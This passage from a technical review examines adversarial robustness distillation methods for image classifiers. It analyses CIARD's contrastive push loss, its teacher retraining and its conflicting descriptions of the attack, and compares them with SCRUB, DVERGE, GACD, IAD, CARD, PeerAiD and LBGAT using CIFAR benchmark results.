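That reason has to come from the robust teacher. Suppose its softened output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Matching it moves the student's scores by the teacher's probabilities minus the student's. For the student that answers "frog", this difference is (+0.5, +0.2, −0.7). Adding the push gives (+0.35, −0.15, −0.20), so "cat" now rises and "frog" falls. But if the robust term has a weight of 0.5, as at the start of the supplement's algorithm, the sum is (+0.10, −0.25, +0.15) and "frog" rises fastest. Whether the student moves away from the wrong answer can therefore depend on the loss weights.

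### How large the reward can grow

Subtracting a distance from a loss is risky because the optimiser can keep lowering the loss by increasing the distance, even as everything else gets worse. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with SCRUB, a method that makes a trained network forget part of its training data. The student starts as a copy of the original network and learns to disagree with it on the data to be forgotten. This also lowered accuracy on the remaining data. When Kurmanji and colleagues added terms that kept the student close to the original on the remaining data, the loss oscillated.

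SCRUB pushes the student away from the teacher on the data to be forgotten for one epoch, then pulls it back toward the teacher on the remaining data for the next. After alternating this way, it ends with several extra epochs of pulling to repair any damage. Even with this alternation, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that training with SCRUB was unstable at the original learning rate. Its experiments therefore used a lower rate and limited the push to the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

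CIARD has neither of these safeguards. It pushes and pulls in the same update, and its algorithm has no point at which the push stops. But its reward has a ceiling that SCRUB's does not. SCRUB maximises KL(t‖s), which grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's answer approaches zero. CIARD puts the student first, and for a given teacher output,

$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t) \;\le\; -\log \min_i t_i$$

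In the example, the ceiling on the reward is log 10, or about 2.3. Without the temperature of 4 it would be about 8.3, so softening the outputs also limits the reward. CIARD also applies the push and the robust teacher's pull to the same images, while SCRUB pushes and pulls on different data.

A bounded reward can still distort what the student learns. If the robust and push terms have equal weights and temperatures, and both put the student first as in CIARD's equations, they combine into

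$$\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t') - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t) = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{t_i}{t'_i}$$

This sum is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the class with the highest ratio of t′ to t. In the example, the ratios for cat, dog and frog are 6, 0.375 and 1. A student that matches the robust teacher's output scores −0.78, while one that gives "cat" a probability of 1 scores −1.79. If the teacher comes first in the robust term, the student with the lowest score still gives "cat" a probability above 0.9.

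The push therefore removes much of the student's incentive to copy the robust teacher's uncertainty on these images. That could be harmful, because Lee and Chung found that a student generalises better when its robust teacher is uncertain on images the student cannot learn to classify robustly. *CIARD* does not report whether its push makes students overconfident on such images.

On the other hand, the ratio can correct the robust teacher. If the robust teacher also answers "dog", with an output of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), "cat" still has the highest ratio. But if its output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the highest ratio goes to "frog", which is also wrong.

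The actual push is weaker than these calculations suggest because CIARD's push algorithm omits the factor T² used in ordinary distillation. The effects in the table are therefore a quarter as large when measured on the student's raw scores.

### Two descriptions of the attack

The paper and its supplement disagree about how CIARD makes its attacked images. According to the main text of *CIARD*, PGD looks for the point where the student and the clean teacher disagree most:

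$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(s(x+\delta)\,\|\,t(x+\delta)\big)$$

The supplement's algorithm instead uses the same attack as ARD and MTARD, which increases the student's cross-entropy with the true label and does not use the clean teacher.

These two attacks can select different kinds of image. Suppose the first of three classes is correct for images A and B. On A, the clean teacher gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the student gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). On B, both networks give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The first attack scores A at 0.78 and B at zero, so it selects A, where the student is already right. The second scores A at 0.51 and B at 2.30, so it selects B, where the student shares the clean teacher's error and the push has no effect.

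The attack in the main text has another problem. In adversarial training, the attack raises the loss and the training step lowers it. Here the attack raises KL(s‖t), and the push then trains the student to raise it further. The easiest way for the attack to create disagreement between the two networks is probably to fool the clean teacher, which has almost no resistance to attack, without fooling the student. AdaAD also searches for disagreement, but it uses a robust teacher and then trains the student to remove the disagreement.

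The published training curves seem more likely to come from the supplement's version. They show the clean teacher becoming more accurate on the attacked images as training continues, whereas an attack with direct access to that teacher's gradients should have kept fooling it. However, the supplement still carries a review-copy notice, so it may describe an earlier version. The paper and the conference's abstract page for *CIARD* link to different code repositories. Anyone reproducing the method should check which attack the code uses before comparing results.

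### What the push adds

*CIARD* tests its two components with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The second component retrains the robust teacher on attacked images while the student trains. Robust accuracy in these tests is measured under the TRADES variant of PGD.

| Components | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.76 | 53.84 |
| Teacher retraining | 88.63 | 54.03 |
| Teacher retraining and push | 88.86 | 54.54 |

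Adding the push raises robust accuracy by 0.51 points and clean accuracy by 0.23 points, or 51 and 23 test images out of 10,000. *CIARD* gives one figure per setting. The table also has no row for the push without teacher retraining, so it cannot show whether the push works with a fixed robust teacher, which is how most people would want to use it.

A comparison within *CIARD* suggests how much results vary for reasons other than the push. With the supplement's attack, removing both components leaves essentially MTARD. Yet the "neither" row is 0.40 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.24 points higher under PGD than the paper's listed MTARD result. These differences are about as large as the effect of the push.

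The supplement to *CIARD* also varies the push weight. The first row below comes from the ablation above, and the others come from this sweep.

| λ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.63 | 54.03 | – |
| 0.8 | 89.06 | 53.85 | 48.48 |
| 1.0 | 88.87 | 54.46 | 48.88 |
| 1.2 | 88.60 | 54.55 | 49.25 |

As λ increases from 0.8 to 1.2, AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.77 points and clean accuracy falls by 0.46. Their average barely changes, going from 68.77% to 68.93%. Within this range, raising λ mostly trades clean accuracy for robustness, much as putting a larger weight on attacked images would.

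The sweep fits poorly with the ablation. At λ = 0.8 the student is slightly less robust under PGD than with no push, so the whole gain in robustness would have to appear between 0.8 and 1.0. Clean accuracy would have to rise between 0 and 0.8 and then fall. Chance or a difference in settings would be a simpler explanation. The sweep fixes α and β at 1, while the supplement's algorithm starts them at 0.5 and adapts them. But the sweep's row for λ = 1.0 matches the paper's main results in every column, so either the main results also used fixed weights or that row comes from a different setup than the other rows.

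CIARD concludes from the sweep that the method is not very sensitive to λ, which holds for changes of 20% in either direction. The sweep doesn't test whether training becomes unstable when λ is 3 or 10, where one would look for the kind of trouble SCRUB had.

### A fixed teacher cannot become more robust

CIARD claims that the push "decouples" clean knowledge from robust knowledge and also makes the clean teacher more robust during training. As evidence, it reports that the clean teacher's accuracy on the attacked images rises when training includes the push. In a run with teacher retraining but no push, that accuracy falls, and the student's robust accuracy improves little.

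However, the clean teacher's weights never change during training, so its accuracy can rise only because the images change. The trainer makes these images by attacking the current student. The curve therefore measures how well attacks on the student transfer to the clean teacher. A new PGD attack aimed directly at the clean teacher would presumably still reduce its accuracy to zero, as such an attack did before training.

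Reinterpreted this way, the curves still suggest that the push partly works as intended, since images that fool the student become less likely to fool the clean teacher. But transfer could weaken for several reasons. The student may have lost the weaknesses it shared with the clean teacher, or it may have replaced them with others. Its gradients may also have become less useful to the attacker, making the attacked images weaker against any network. A simple control would test the same images on a second clean network not used in training. If that network's accuracy rose as much as the clean teacher's, the change would have little to do with pushing away from this particular teacher.

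*CIARD* also doesn't explain how the clean teacher's correct answers on attacked images would help the student. It argues that as the clean teacher makes fewer errors, the images left out of the push contain more accurate robust knowledge, which strengthens training. But on attacked images, the clean teacher affects the student's loss only through the push, which leaves out every image the teacher gets right. Any help from those answers must therefore be indirect.

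### Ensembles with different weaknesses

Research on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, gives a better idea of what reducing transfer can achieve. If each network has different weaknesses, an attack that fools one should fail on the others. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ensembles with this aim.

A weakness in one network can be found by searching for a slightly altered image of a cat that produces the same internal features in that network as a picture of a dog. The altered image still looks like a cat, but the network treats it as a dog. If a second network also classifies it as a dog, the two share a weakness. The diversity between two networks is therefore measured by the second network's cross-entropy loss for the label "dog", averaged over many such images and over both orderings of the networks.

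Yang and colleagues considered subtracting this diversity from the training loss, as CIARD does with its push, but rejected the idea because the reward has no upper bound and training might diverge. Instead, they trained the second network to give the altered image its true label, "cat". This loss cannot fall below zero, and it specifies the right answer as well as the wrong one.

The same change would be easy to make in CIARD. For the three student outputs in the earlier table, the cross-entropy with the true label is 1.20, 0.51 and 2.30, so the student that answers "cat" does best and the one that answers "frog" does worst. The trainer could apply this loss to the same images that now receive the push. *CIARD* does not include this comparison, so its small gain could come from giving these images extra weight rather than from pushing the student away.

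With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one network in an ensemble of three also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% with ADP, an earlier diversity method. The table shows results for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. The transfer attacks come from separate, ordinarily trained ensembles.

| Training | Clean (%) | Transfer attacks (%) | White-box PGD (%) |
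|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | 40.8 |

DVERGE's ensemble correctly classifies 65.0% of images under transfer attacks but only 10.7% when the attacker can use the ensemble's gradients. Accuracy under transfer attacks also drops to 32.0% when the attacker trains a substitute ensemble with DVERGE. Each network still has weaknesses, even though they differ from those of the other networks. Weaker transfer between CIARD's student and its clean teacher is therefore poor evidence that the student is more robust.

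Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered white-box accuracy by 8.1. Yang and colleagues think networks with limited capacity learn fewer robust features when they also have to learn varied fragile ones. In CIARD's sweep, by contrast, a stronger push slightly lowered clean accuracy and slightly raised robustness. This again suggests that the push works more by adding weight to attacked images than by diversifying weaknesses.

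CIARD also differs from DVERGE in pushing one student away from a fixed clean teacher. DVERGE updates all its networks in turn so that every pair diverges, and Yang and colleagues contrast this with moving a single network away from fixed, pretrained ones. Because CIARD pushes its student away from the errors of only one clean teacher, the student can still develop fragile features that the teacher doesn't use.

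Theory also suggests that different errors are not enough to prevent attacks from transferring. *TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on how well attacks transfer between two networks. The bounds depend on how similar the networks' input gradients are and how smooth the networks are, meaning how slowly those gradients change as the input moves. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries very close together, so an attack that crosses one boundary may cross the other. The bounds guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth. CIARD's push doesn't directly constrain gradient similarity or smoothness, because it compares only the two networks' outputs at one attacked point. Any added smoothness probably comes from the robust teacher.

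ADP, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), avoids rewarding a wrong answer in a different way. It encourages networks to differ only in the probabilities below their top prediction, so all of them can still choose the correct class. The original tests gave 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

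### Repelling other images and discounting errors

CIARD calls its push loss "contrastive", but the term usually refers to learning that pulls together two representations of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a single robust teacher in *Feature Distillation With Guided Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Their method, GACD, compares features from the layer before the raw scores. For a picture of a cat, it pulls the student's features towards the teacher's features for the same picture, and pushes the student's features for pictures of other classes away from those teacher features.

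A small model h estimates the probability that a teacher's features T and a student's features S come from the same image. Training maximises

$$w\Big[\log h(T, S^+) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(1-h(T, S_i^-)\big)\Big]$$

S⁺ comes from the same image as T, and each S⁻ comes from an image of another class. Because h lies between 0 and 1, neither logarithm can exceed zero, so the student gains little by further separating features that are already far apart.

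GACD handles the teacher's errors through the weight w, which is the teacher's probability for the true class. An image whose true class the teacher gives probability 0.8 counts eight times as much as one where it gives 0.1. Bai and colleagues considered removing misclassified images but wanted to keep the training data. CIARD's push acts only on the teacher's mistakes, which GACD mostly ignores. Discounting an error is safer because it cannot send the student to a different wrong answer, but it teaches the student little about those images. The CGARD method of Li and colleagues looks for a nearby image on which the robust teacher does at least as well as on the clean image, so it gives the student a better target instead of pushing it away from a bad one.

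GACD's results are mixed. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher. GACD+AFT is an extended version of the method.

| Method | ResNet-18 student (%) | MobileNetV2 student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 79.49 / 51.21 | 79.47 / 50.22 |
| GACD | 84.14 / 42.12 | 81.84 / 39.51 |
| GACD+AFT | 82.73 / 52.75 | 79.59 / 50.10 |

The contrastive loss on its own produced students that were more accurate but much less robust than ARD's. The extended version beat ARD by 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy with the ResNet-18 student, but the two methods performed almost identically with MobileNetV2.

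## Updating the teachers as the student improves

CIARD updates its robust teacher during training but keeps its clean teacher fixed. The updates address a problem that *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reported four years earlier. A robust teacher learns from images altered to fool the teacher, but during distillation it has to label images altered to fool the student. Zhu and colleagues found that as a student trained on CIFAR-10, a fixed teacher misclassified more and more of these images, while its accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

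The attacks probably become harder for the teacher because the student improves. An attack on a fragile student can exploit weaknesses that a robust teacher does not have. Once the student is more robust, the attack has to alter features that both networks use. In *PeerAiD*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on CIFAR-100, where their robust ResNet-18 teacher correctly classified 57.30% of clean test images, 39.46% of images altered to fool the student, and 24.15% of images altered to fool the teacher itself.

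This problem can affect AdaAD, MTARD and CIARD, which take the teacher's output from the attacked image. ARD and RSLAD take it from the clean image, so their targets never get worse.

### Relying less on the teacher

Zhu and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed how closely the student follows it. They sorted the attacked training images into three cases:

- The teacher is right on both the clean and the attacked image, so the student should follow it.
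- The teacher is right on the clean image but wrong on the attacked one, so the student should follow it only in part and also use its own output on the clean image.
- The teacher is wrong on both, so the student should use only its own output.

As training continues, images move from the first case to the second. A fourth case, in which the teacher is wrong on the clean image and right on the attacked one, can occasionally occur because the attacks target the student and may correct the teacher by accident. Zhu and colleagues ruled this case out on the grounds that an attack only makes a wrong answer worse, which would be true if the attacks targeted the teacher.

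Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), adds one term to an existing distillation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x^*)\,\|\,s(x)\big), \qquad \alpha = \big(t'_y(x^*)\big)^{\beta}$$

Here t′_y(x*) is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the attacked image. The new term trains the student to match its own output on the clean image when it sees the attacked one, and it gets more weight when t′_y(x*) is low. With β = 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used, α falls slowly as this probability drops, to 0.93 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.01. The student's own outputs are unreliable early in training, so α stays at 1 for the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10.

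When Zhu and colleagues added IAD to ARD with a ResNet-18 student, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.05% to 48.66% with one teacher and from 49.92% to 50.17% with another. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

These gains probably do not come from detecting an unreliable teacher. The added term is essentially the penalty that TRADES uses, and giving it a constant weight has a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues raised a constant weight from 0.5 to 4, PGD accuracy rose from 52.77% to 55.78% and clean accuracy fell from 81.46% to 77.34%. They also tested partial reliance on its own by reducing the teacher's weight in a two-teacher method that uses outputs on attacked images, and PGD accuracy rose by only 0.13 points.

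### CIARD: retraining on the student's attacked images

CIARD tries to correct the teacher instead. The robust teacher stays fixed for the first 50 of 300 epochs, while the student learns the basics from it. After that, each batch updates the student and then trains the teacher on the same attacked images with their true labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(t'(x^*), y\big)$$

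This looks like ordinary adversarial training, except that the teacher learns from images designed to fool the student. The teacher could therefore become better at classifying these images without becoming more robust itself.

In *CIARD*'s ablation, retraining the teacher raised a ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.87 points and its PGD accuracy by 0.19 points. Retraining was meant to preserve robustness, but it mostly improved clean accuracy. The ablation's baseline also differs from the paper's MTARD result on both metrics, without explanation. The clean gain is about twice the difference in clean accuracy, so it is more likely to be real than the robust gain, which is smaller than the difference in PGD accuracy.

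Retraining the robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, increases the time per epoch from 111 to 141 seconds on one graphics card, according to the supplement to *CIARD*. Over the 250 epochs in which the teacher changes, this adds about two hours.

The paper's main text gives the teacher a learning rate of 0.00001, but the algorithm in the supplement gives 0.01. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough comparison. With a batch size of 64, the teacher receives about 195,000 updates, so the product is about 2 at the lower rate and 2,000 at the higher one, compared with about 12,000 for the student. The teacher may hardly change at the lower rate, but it could become a substantially different network at the higher one.

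### CARD: taking turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, update the two networks in turn. Their method, Cyclic Adversarial Robustness Distillation, has three stages:

1. Distil a student from the robust teacher with an existing method, such as AdaAD.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher on the student's outputs for 20 epochs.
3. Freeze the refined teacher and continue training the same student for 30 epochs, with the same loss as in the first stage.

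The second stage is unusual because the weaker network supplies the targets for the stronger one. On CIFAR-10, for example, a WideResNet-28-10 teacher scores 53.77% under AutoAttack and its AdaAD student 51.90%. If the teacher simply copied the student, it would probably get worse. Li and colleagues therefore choose the images for the comparison with two searches, both within the usual budget of 8/255:

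$$x^{\text{inv}} = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(s(x+\delta), y\big)$$

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,t'(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first search does the reverse of an attack by slightly altering an image so that the student gives the correct class more probability. The altered image is called an inverse adversarial example. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, all the networks classified more than 96% of such images correctly, compared with about 84% of clean ones. The search uses the true label, so the student's improved output also contains information about it.

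The second search finds the altered image on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image. This is RSLAD's attack with the teacher and student swapped. Unlike CIARD's attack, it targets the teacher, so the refinement still trains the teacher against its own weaknesses.

The teacher then learns to match the student in both places:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refine}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,t'(x^{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x^{\text{inv}})\,\|\,t'(x)\big)$$

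In one CIFAR-10 run, this raised the teacher's accuracy under a ten-step attack from 58.32% to 59.10%. After the third stage, the student's accuracy under the same kind of attack had risen from 56.57% to 56.74%, a gain about a fifth as large as the teacher's.

### When a correct prediction survives

Li and colleagues also prove a condition under which matching the student cannot leave the teacher with a wrong answer. Let q be the student's output and p the teacher's output after refinement. The margin m is the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. If m is positive and

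$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < \frac{m^2}{2}$$

then the teacher also ranks the correct class first.

Suppose the student's output for cat, dog and frog is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and the image shows a cat. The margin is 0.6, so the KL divergence must be below 0.18. A teacher output of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) has a divergence of 0.16 and is correct, while an output of (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) has a divergence of 0.29 and is wrong.

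The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, under which no class's probability can differ between q and p by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. For a divergence of 0.18, this limit is 0.3. In the worst case, the correct class loses 0.3 and its closest rival gains 0.3, which just closes a margin of 0.6. The bound is slightly conservative in this example, since the teacher's answer cannot change until the divergence reaches about 0.22.

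The condition is very strict when the student is unsure. At a margin of 0.1, the divergence must be below 0.005, so the two outputs have to be almost identical. The theorem also covers only images the student gets right. Where the student is wrong and the teacher was right, refinement can introduce an error, and the theorem does not limit how often this happens.

A second theorem extends the result to a whole set of images. The teacher's error rate after refinement is at most the student's error rate plus the share of images on which the student is right but the two outputs are too far apart. On clean images, the teacher starts with an error rate of about 15%, and the student's error rate on inverse adversarial examples is below 4%. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement if that share is below about 11%, but Li and colleagues do not report it. For attacked images, the theorem covers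 only the images that the disagreement search finds, so it does not guarantee robustness to other changes within the budget.

### One cycle or two

After the third stage, the trainer can refine the teacher again and repeat the process. The table shows clean and AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students, with AdaAD as the base method.

| Teacher and dataset | AdaAD alone (%) | One cycle (%) | Two cycles (%) |
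|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 84.05 / 51.90 | 84.15 / 52.26 | 84.39 / 52.22 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 84.28 / 52.02 | 84.45 / 52.22 | 84.49 / 52.34 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 58.91 / 27.80 | 59.66 / 28.19 | 59.68 / 28.19 |

The first cycle adds 0.2 to 0.4 points of robust accuracy. The second adds almost nothing on average, even with its own tuned value of λ (0.7 instead of 0.2), and accuracy under 20-step PGD falls slightly in all three settings.

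Part of the first cycle's gain comes from training the student for longer. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by continuing for 30 epochs with the original teacher. This raised a MobileNetV2 student's AutoAttack accuracy from 25.55% to 26.15%, while refining the teacher first raised it to 26.40%. Refinement had a larger effect on clean accuracy, which fell from 57.95% to 57.09% with extra training alone but rose to 58.24% when the teacher was refined first. With a ResNet-18 student, refinement added 1.18 points of clean accuracy and 0.27 points of robust accuracy over extra training alone.

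These figures resemble CIARD's gains of 0.87 and 0.19 points, although the two methods update the teacher very differently. In both cases, a better teacher seems mainly to help the student keep its clean accuracy.

Results with other base methods are less consistent. With AdaAD plus IGDM, one cycle raised a ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.17% to 29.00%. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 teacher, it raised a MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy by 0.49 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.68 points. With ARD on ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.0, but the test set had only 500 images, so one point equals five images.

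Li and colleagues also tried updating both networks at once for 30 epochs, which is closer to what CIARD does. The MobileNetV2 student reached 56.93% clean and 26.30% robust accuracy, about the same as with an unchanged teacher. The joint version used different learning rates, so this result is only moderate evidence for updating the networks in turn.

### Training both networks from the start

Other methods don't use a pretrained teacher. In PeerAiD, a second network called the peer starts from random weights and trains alongside the student. It learns from adversarial images made to fool the student, and its loss has one term for the true labels and another that pulls its output toward the student's.

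The peer comes to specialize in images that attack the student. Jung and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 it correctly classified 69.19% of these images, 30 points more than the fixed robust teacher, and 75.63% of clean images. Its accuracy was 0% on images made with PGD to attack the peer itself. A network can therefore label images that attack the student well without being robust. CIARD's teacher starts out robust, but its later training has the same limitation, so higher accuracy on images that attack the student would not show that the teacher has become more robust.

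PeerAiD's ResNet-18 student reached 85.01% clean and 52.57% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.41% and 50.08% for AdaAD. But Jung and colleagues averaged the PeerAiD student's weights over later epochs, but not the AdaAD student's, and AdaAD's ResNet-18 teacher was fairly small. When Li and colleagues reran the methods with a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher or peer, AdaAD did better, with 84.28% clean and 52.02% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.63% and 50.25% for PeerAiD.

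*Adversarial Concurrent Training* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2020) trains a robust network together with an ordinary one, which acts as the clean teacher but also keeps learning. The attack searches for an image that raises the robust network's loss, which includes its disagreement with the ordinary network's output on the clean image. Each network then learns from the true labels and, with weight α, from the other network's output.

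Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the robust ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.93% to 55.12% and lowered its clean accuracy by about one percentage point. The ordinary network's clean accuracy fell more, from 95.29% to 90.12%. At α = 1, with no true labels, both networks scored 10%, which is chance for ten classes. They could minimize the loss by matching each other's outputs, even if those outputs were useless. Networks that teach each other therefore need an outside source of correct answers. CARD gets these from the pretrained teacher and from the labels in its inverse search.

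The robust network scored 53.73% under 100-step PGD, compared with 52.15% for TRADES, and was also more accurate on clean images. Arani and colleagues averaged these results over three runs, and the gap is several times the spread between runs.

### The risk of an overconfident teacher

CIARD retrains its teacher so that attacks crafted against the student fool the teacher less often. But Lee and Chung found that when such attacks hardly affect a robust teacher, that teacher tends to produce worse students. Their later work links a teacher's confidence on unlearnable images to robust overfitting. The decline Zhu and colleagues saw in fixed teachers may therefore be partly useful.

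These findings are compatible if the student benefits from the teacher's uncertainty but not from its errors. Suppose an attacked image shows a cat, and the teacher's output for cat, dog and frog is (0.35, 0.55, 0.10). Changing it to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) would correct the answer without changing the entropy. Cross-entropy with the true label keeps pushing the output past this point towards (1, 0, 0), which removes the uncertainty as well as the error.

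The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who refined the same CIFAR-100 teacher with different targets and then continued training the same ResNet-18 student from each version of the teacher.

| Targets for refining the teacher | Student clean (%) | Student AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 58.48 | 27.92 |
| True labels only | 61.85 | 23.64 |
| Teacher's own clean output, plus true labels on clean images | 61.75 | 26.49 |
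| Student's output on inverse adversarial examples | 60.98 | 27.73 |
| Student's output on clean images | 58.76 | 27.96 |
| CARD, which uses both student outputs | 59.66 | 28.19 |

Compared with no refinement, refining the teacher with true labels alone lowered the student's robust accuracy by 4.28 points and raised its clean accuracy by 3.37 points. Refining the teacher with the student's soft labels caused no comparable loss in robust accuracy. These results are consistent with confident teachers causing the harm, but Li and colleagues did not report the entropy of the refined teachers' outputs. True labels could also have changed the teacher in some other harmful way.

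The result may not apply to CIARD, because the amount of retraining differs. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is about 110 for Li and colleagues' refinement. For CIARD, it is about 2 with the learning rate in the paper and 2,000 with the one in the supplement. At the lower rate, the retraining may be too slight to do much damage. At the higher rate, it would be many times heavier than the refinement that harmed this student, and CIARD's small gain in robustness would be surprising. Anyone reproducing CIARD should therefore determine the correct learning rate first.

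The student in *PeerAiD* (2024) does well even though its peer learns largely from true labels and resists most of the student's attacks. This may not be a counterexample, because the paper's supplement gives the peer's soft labels a weight of zero in the student's loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Unless two weights are mixed up in the supplement, the peer affects the student on those datasets only by helping to choose the attacked images, and a confident peer could do little harm that way.

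### A test of hard-label retraining

A controlled experiment could separate the teacher's accuracy from its confidence. It would start from one student and one robust teacher, and continue training with four versions of the teacher:

1. The original teacher, left unchanged.
2. A teacher retrained on the student's attacked images with true labels, as in CIARD.
3. A teacher retrained on the same images, with its original output on the clean image as the target.
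4. The second teacher, with its temperature raised until its outputs are as uncertain as the original teacher's.

The fourth version matters most because raising the temperature changes the teacher's confidence but not its answers. If the second teacher produces a worse student than the first and the fourth does not, confidence is the cause. If both produce worse students than the first, the retraining did some other damage. If the second teacher's student is the best of the four, the concern about hard labels is misplaced, at least for that amount of retraining.

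The experiment should use both of CIARD's learning rates and several random seeds, because most effects in this area are below half a point. It should also record each teacher's entropy on unlearnable images, the share of attacks that transfer to it, and any robust overfitting in the student.

### When to stop

One cycle is a sensible default on current evidence. A second cycle takes another 20 epochs for the teacher and 30 for the student, and it did not reliably improve robustness in any of the three settings Li and colleagues tested.

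Anyone who continues updating the teacher should compare each new student with one trained for the same number of extra epochs under the old teacher, using a strong attack and images kept out of both training and the final test. If the new teacher's advantage is no larger than the variation between runs, it is better to keep the previous student. Stopping also makes sense if the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images falls sharply, even if the student has not yet become worse, because robust overfitting can appear late in training.

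CIARD updates its teacher with every batch after epoch 50, so it has no separate cycles to count. The trainer can save copies of the teacher at intervals and freeze the one whose student does best on held-out images. The teacher's accuracy on images attacked to fool the student is a poor guide to which copy to choose, since PeerAiD's peer network scored 69% on that measure and 0% when attacked directly.

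## Training without a robust teacher

Most of the methods described so far need a robust teacher. Training a robust version of a large pretrained model can be too expensive, so the only available teacher may be a clean one. Plain distillation from a clean teacher doesn't make the student robust, so robustness has to come from another part of the training.

### LBGAT: a clean network in place of the label

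Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, kept the attacked images of adversarial training and changed the target. For each batch, they attack the robust network s with 10 PGD steps, then train it to give the same raw scores on x* that a clean network t gives on x. In the simpler version, BGAT, the clean network is fixed. In the full method, LBGAT, both networks start from random weights and learn together:

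$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(z_s(x^*),\, z_t(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(t(x), y\big)$$

Here z denotes the raw scores and MSE the mean squared difference. The robustness comes from the attacked images, as in ordinary adversarial training. Only the clean network has a loss term for the true label. This term also prevents the collapse that Arani and colleagues saw when two networks learned only from each other.

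LBGAT may avoid the harm that Zi and colleagues found in a clean teacher's confident soft labels, because its clean network can change during training. Suppose the clean network scores cat, dog and frog at 6, 3 and 0 on a picture of a cat, and the robust network scores them at 2, 3 and 0 on the attacked version. The squared term pushes the robust network's "cat" score up and the clean network's down, with a gradient of 2.67 on each. The label pushes the clean network's "cat" score back up, but with a gradient of only 0.05, because the network is already 95% sure of "cat". The clean network therefore becomes less confident until the label's gradient is large enough to balance the squared term's.

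The table compares LBGAT with TRADES, using a WideResNet-34-10 as the robust network and a ResNet-18 as the clean one. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, with both attacks at a budget of 0.031. The last row shows LBGAT with the TRADES penalty added.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 30.93 / 26.87 |
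| LBGAT | 88.22 / 57.55 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 33.01 / 27.05 |
| LBGAT with TRADES penalty | 81.98 / 57.78 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 35.50 / 29.34 |

LBGAT mainly improves clean accuracy, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it also improves robustness by 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack. With the penalty, LBGAT beats TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under AutoAttack, so the clean network improves the trade-off there. On CIFAR-10, the same version gains half a point of robustness but loses 2.9 points of clean accuracy.

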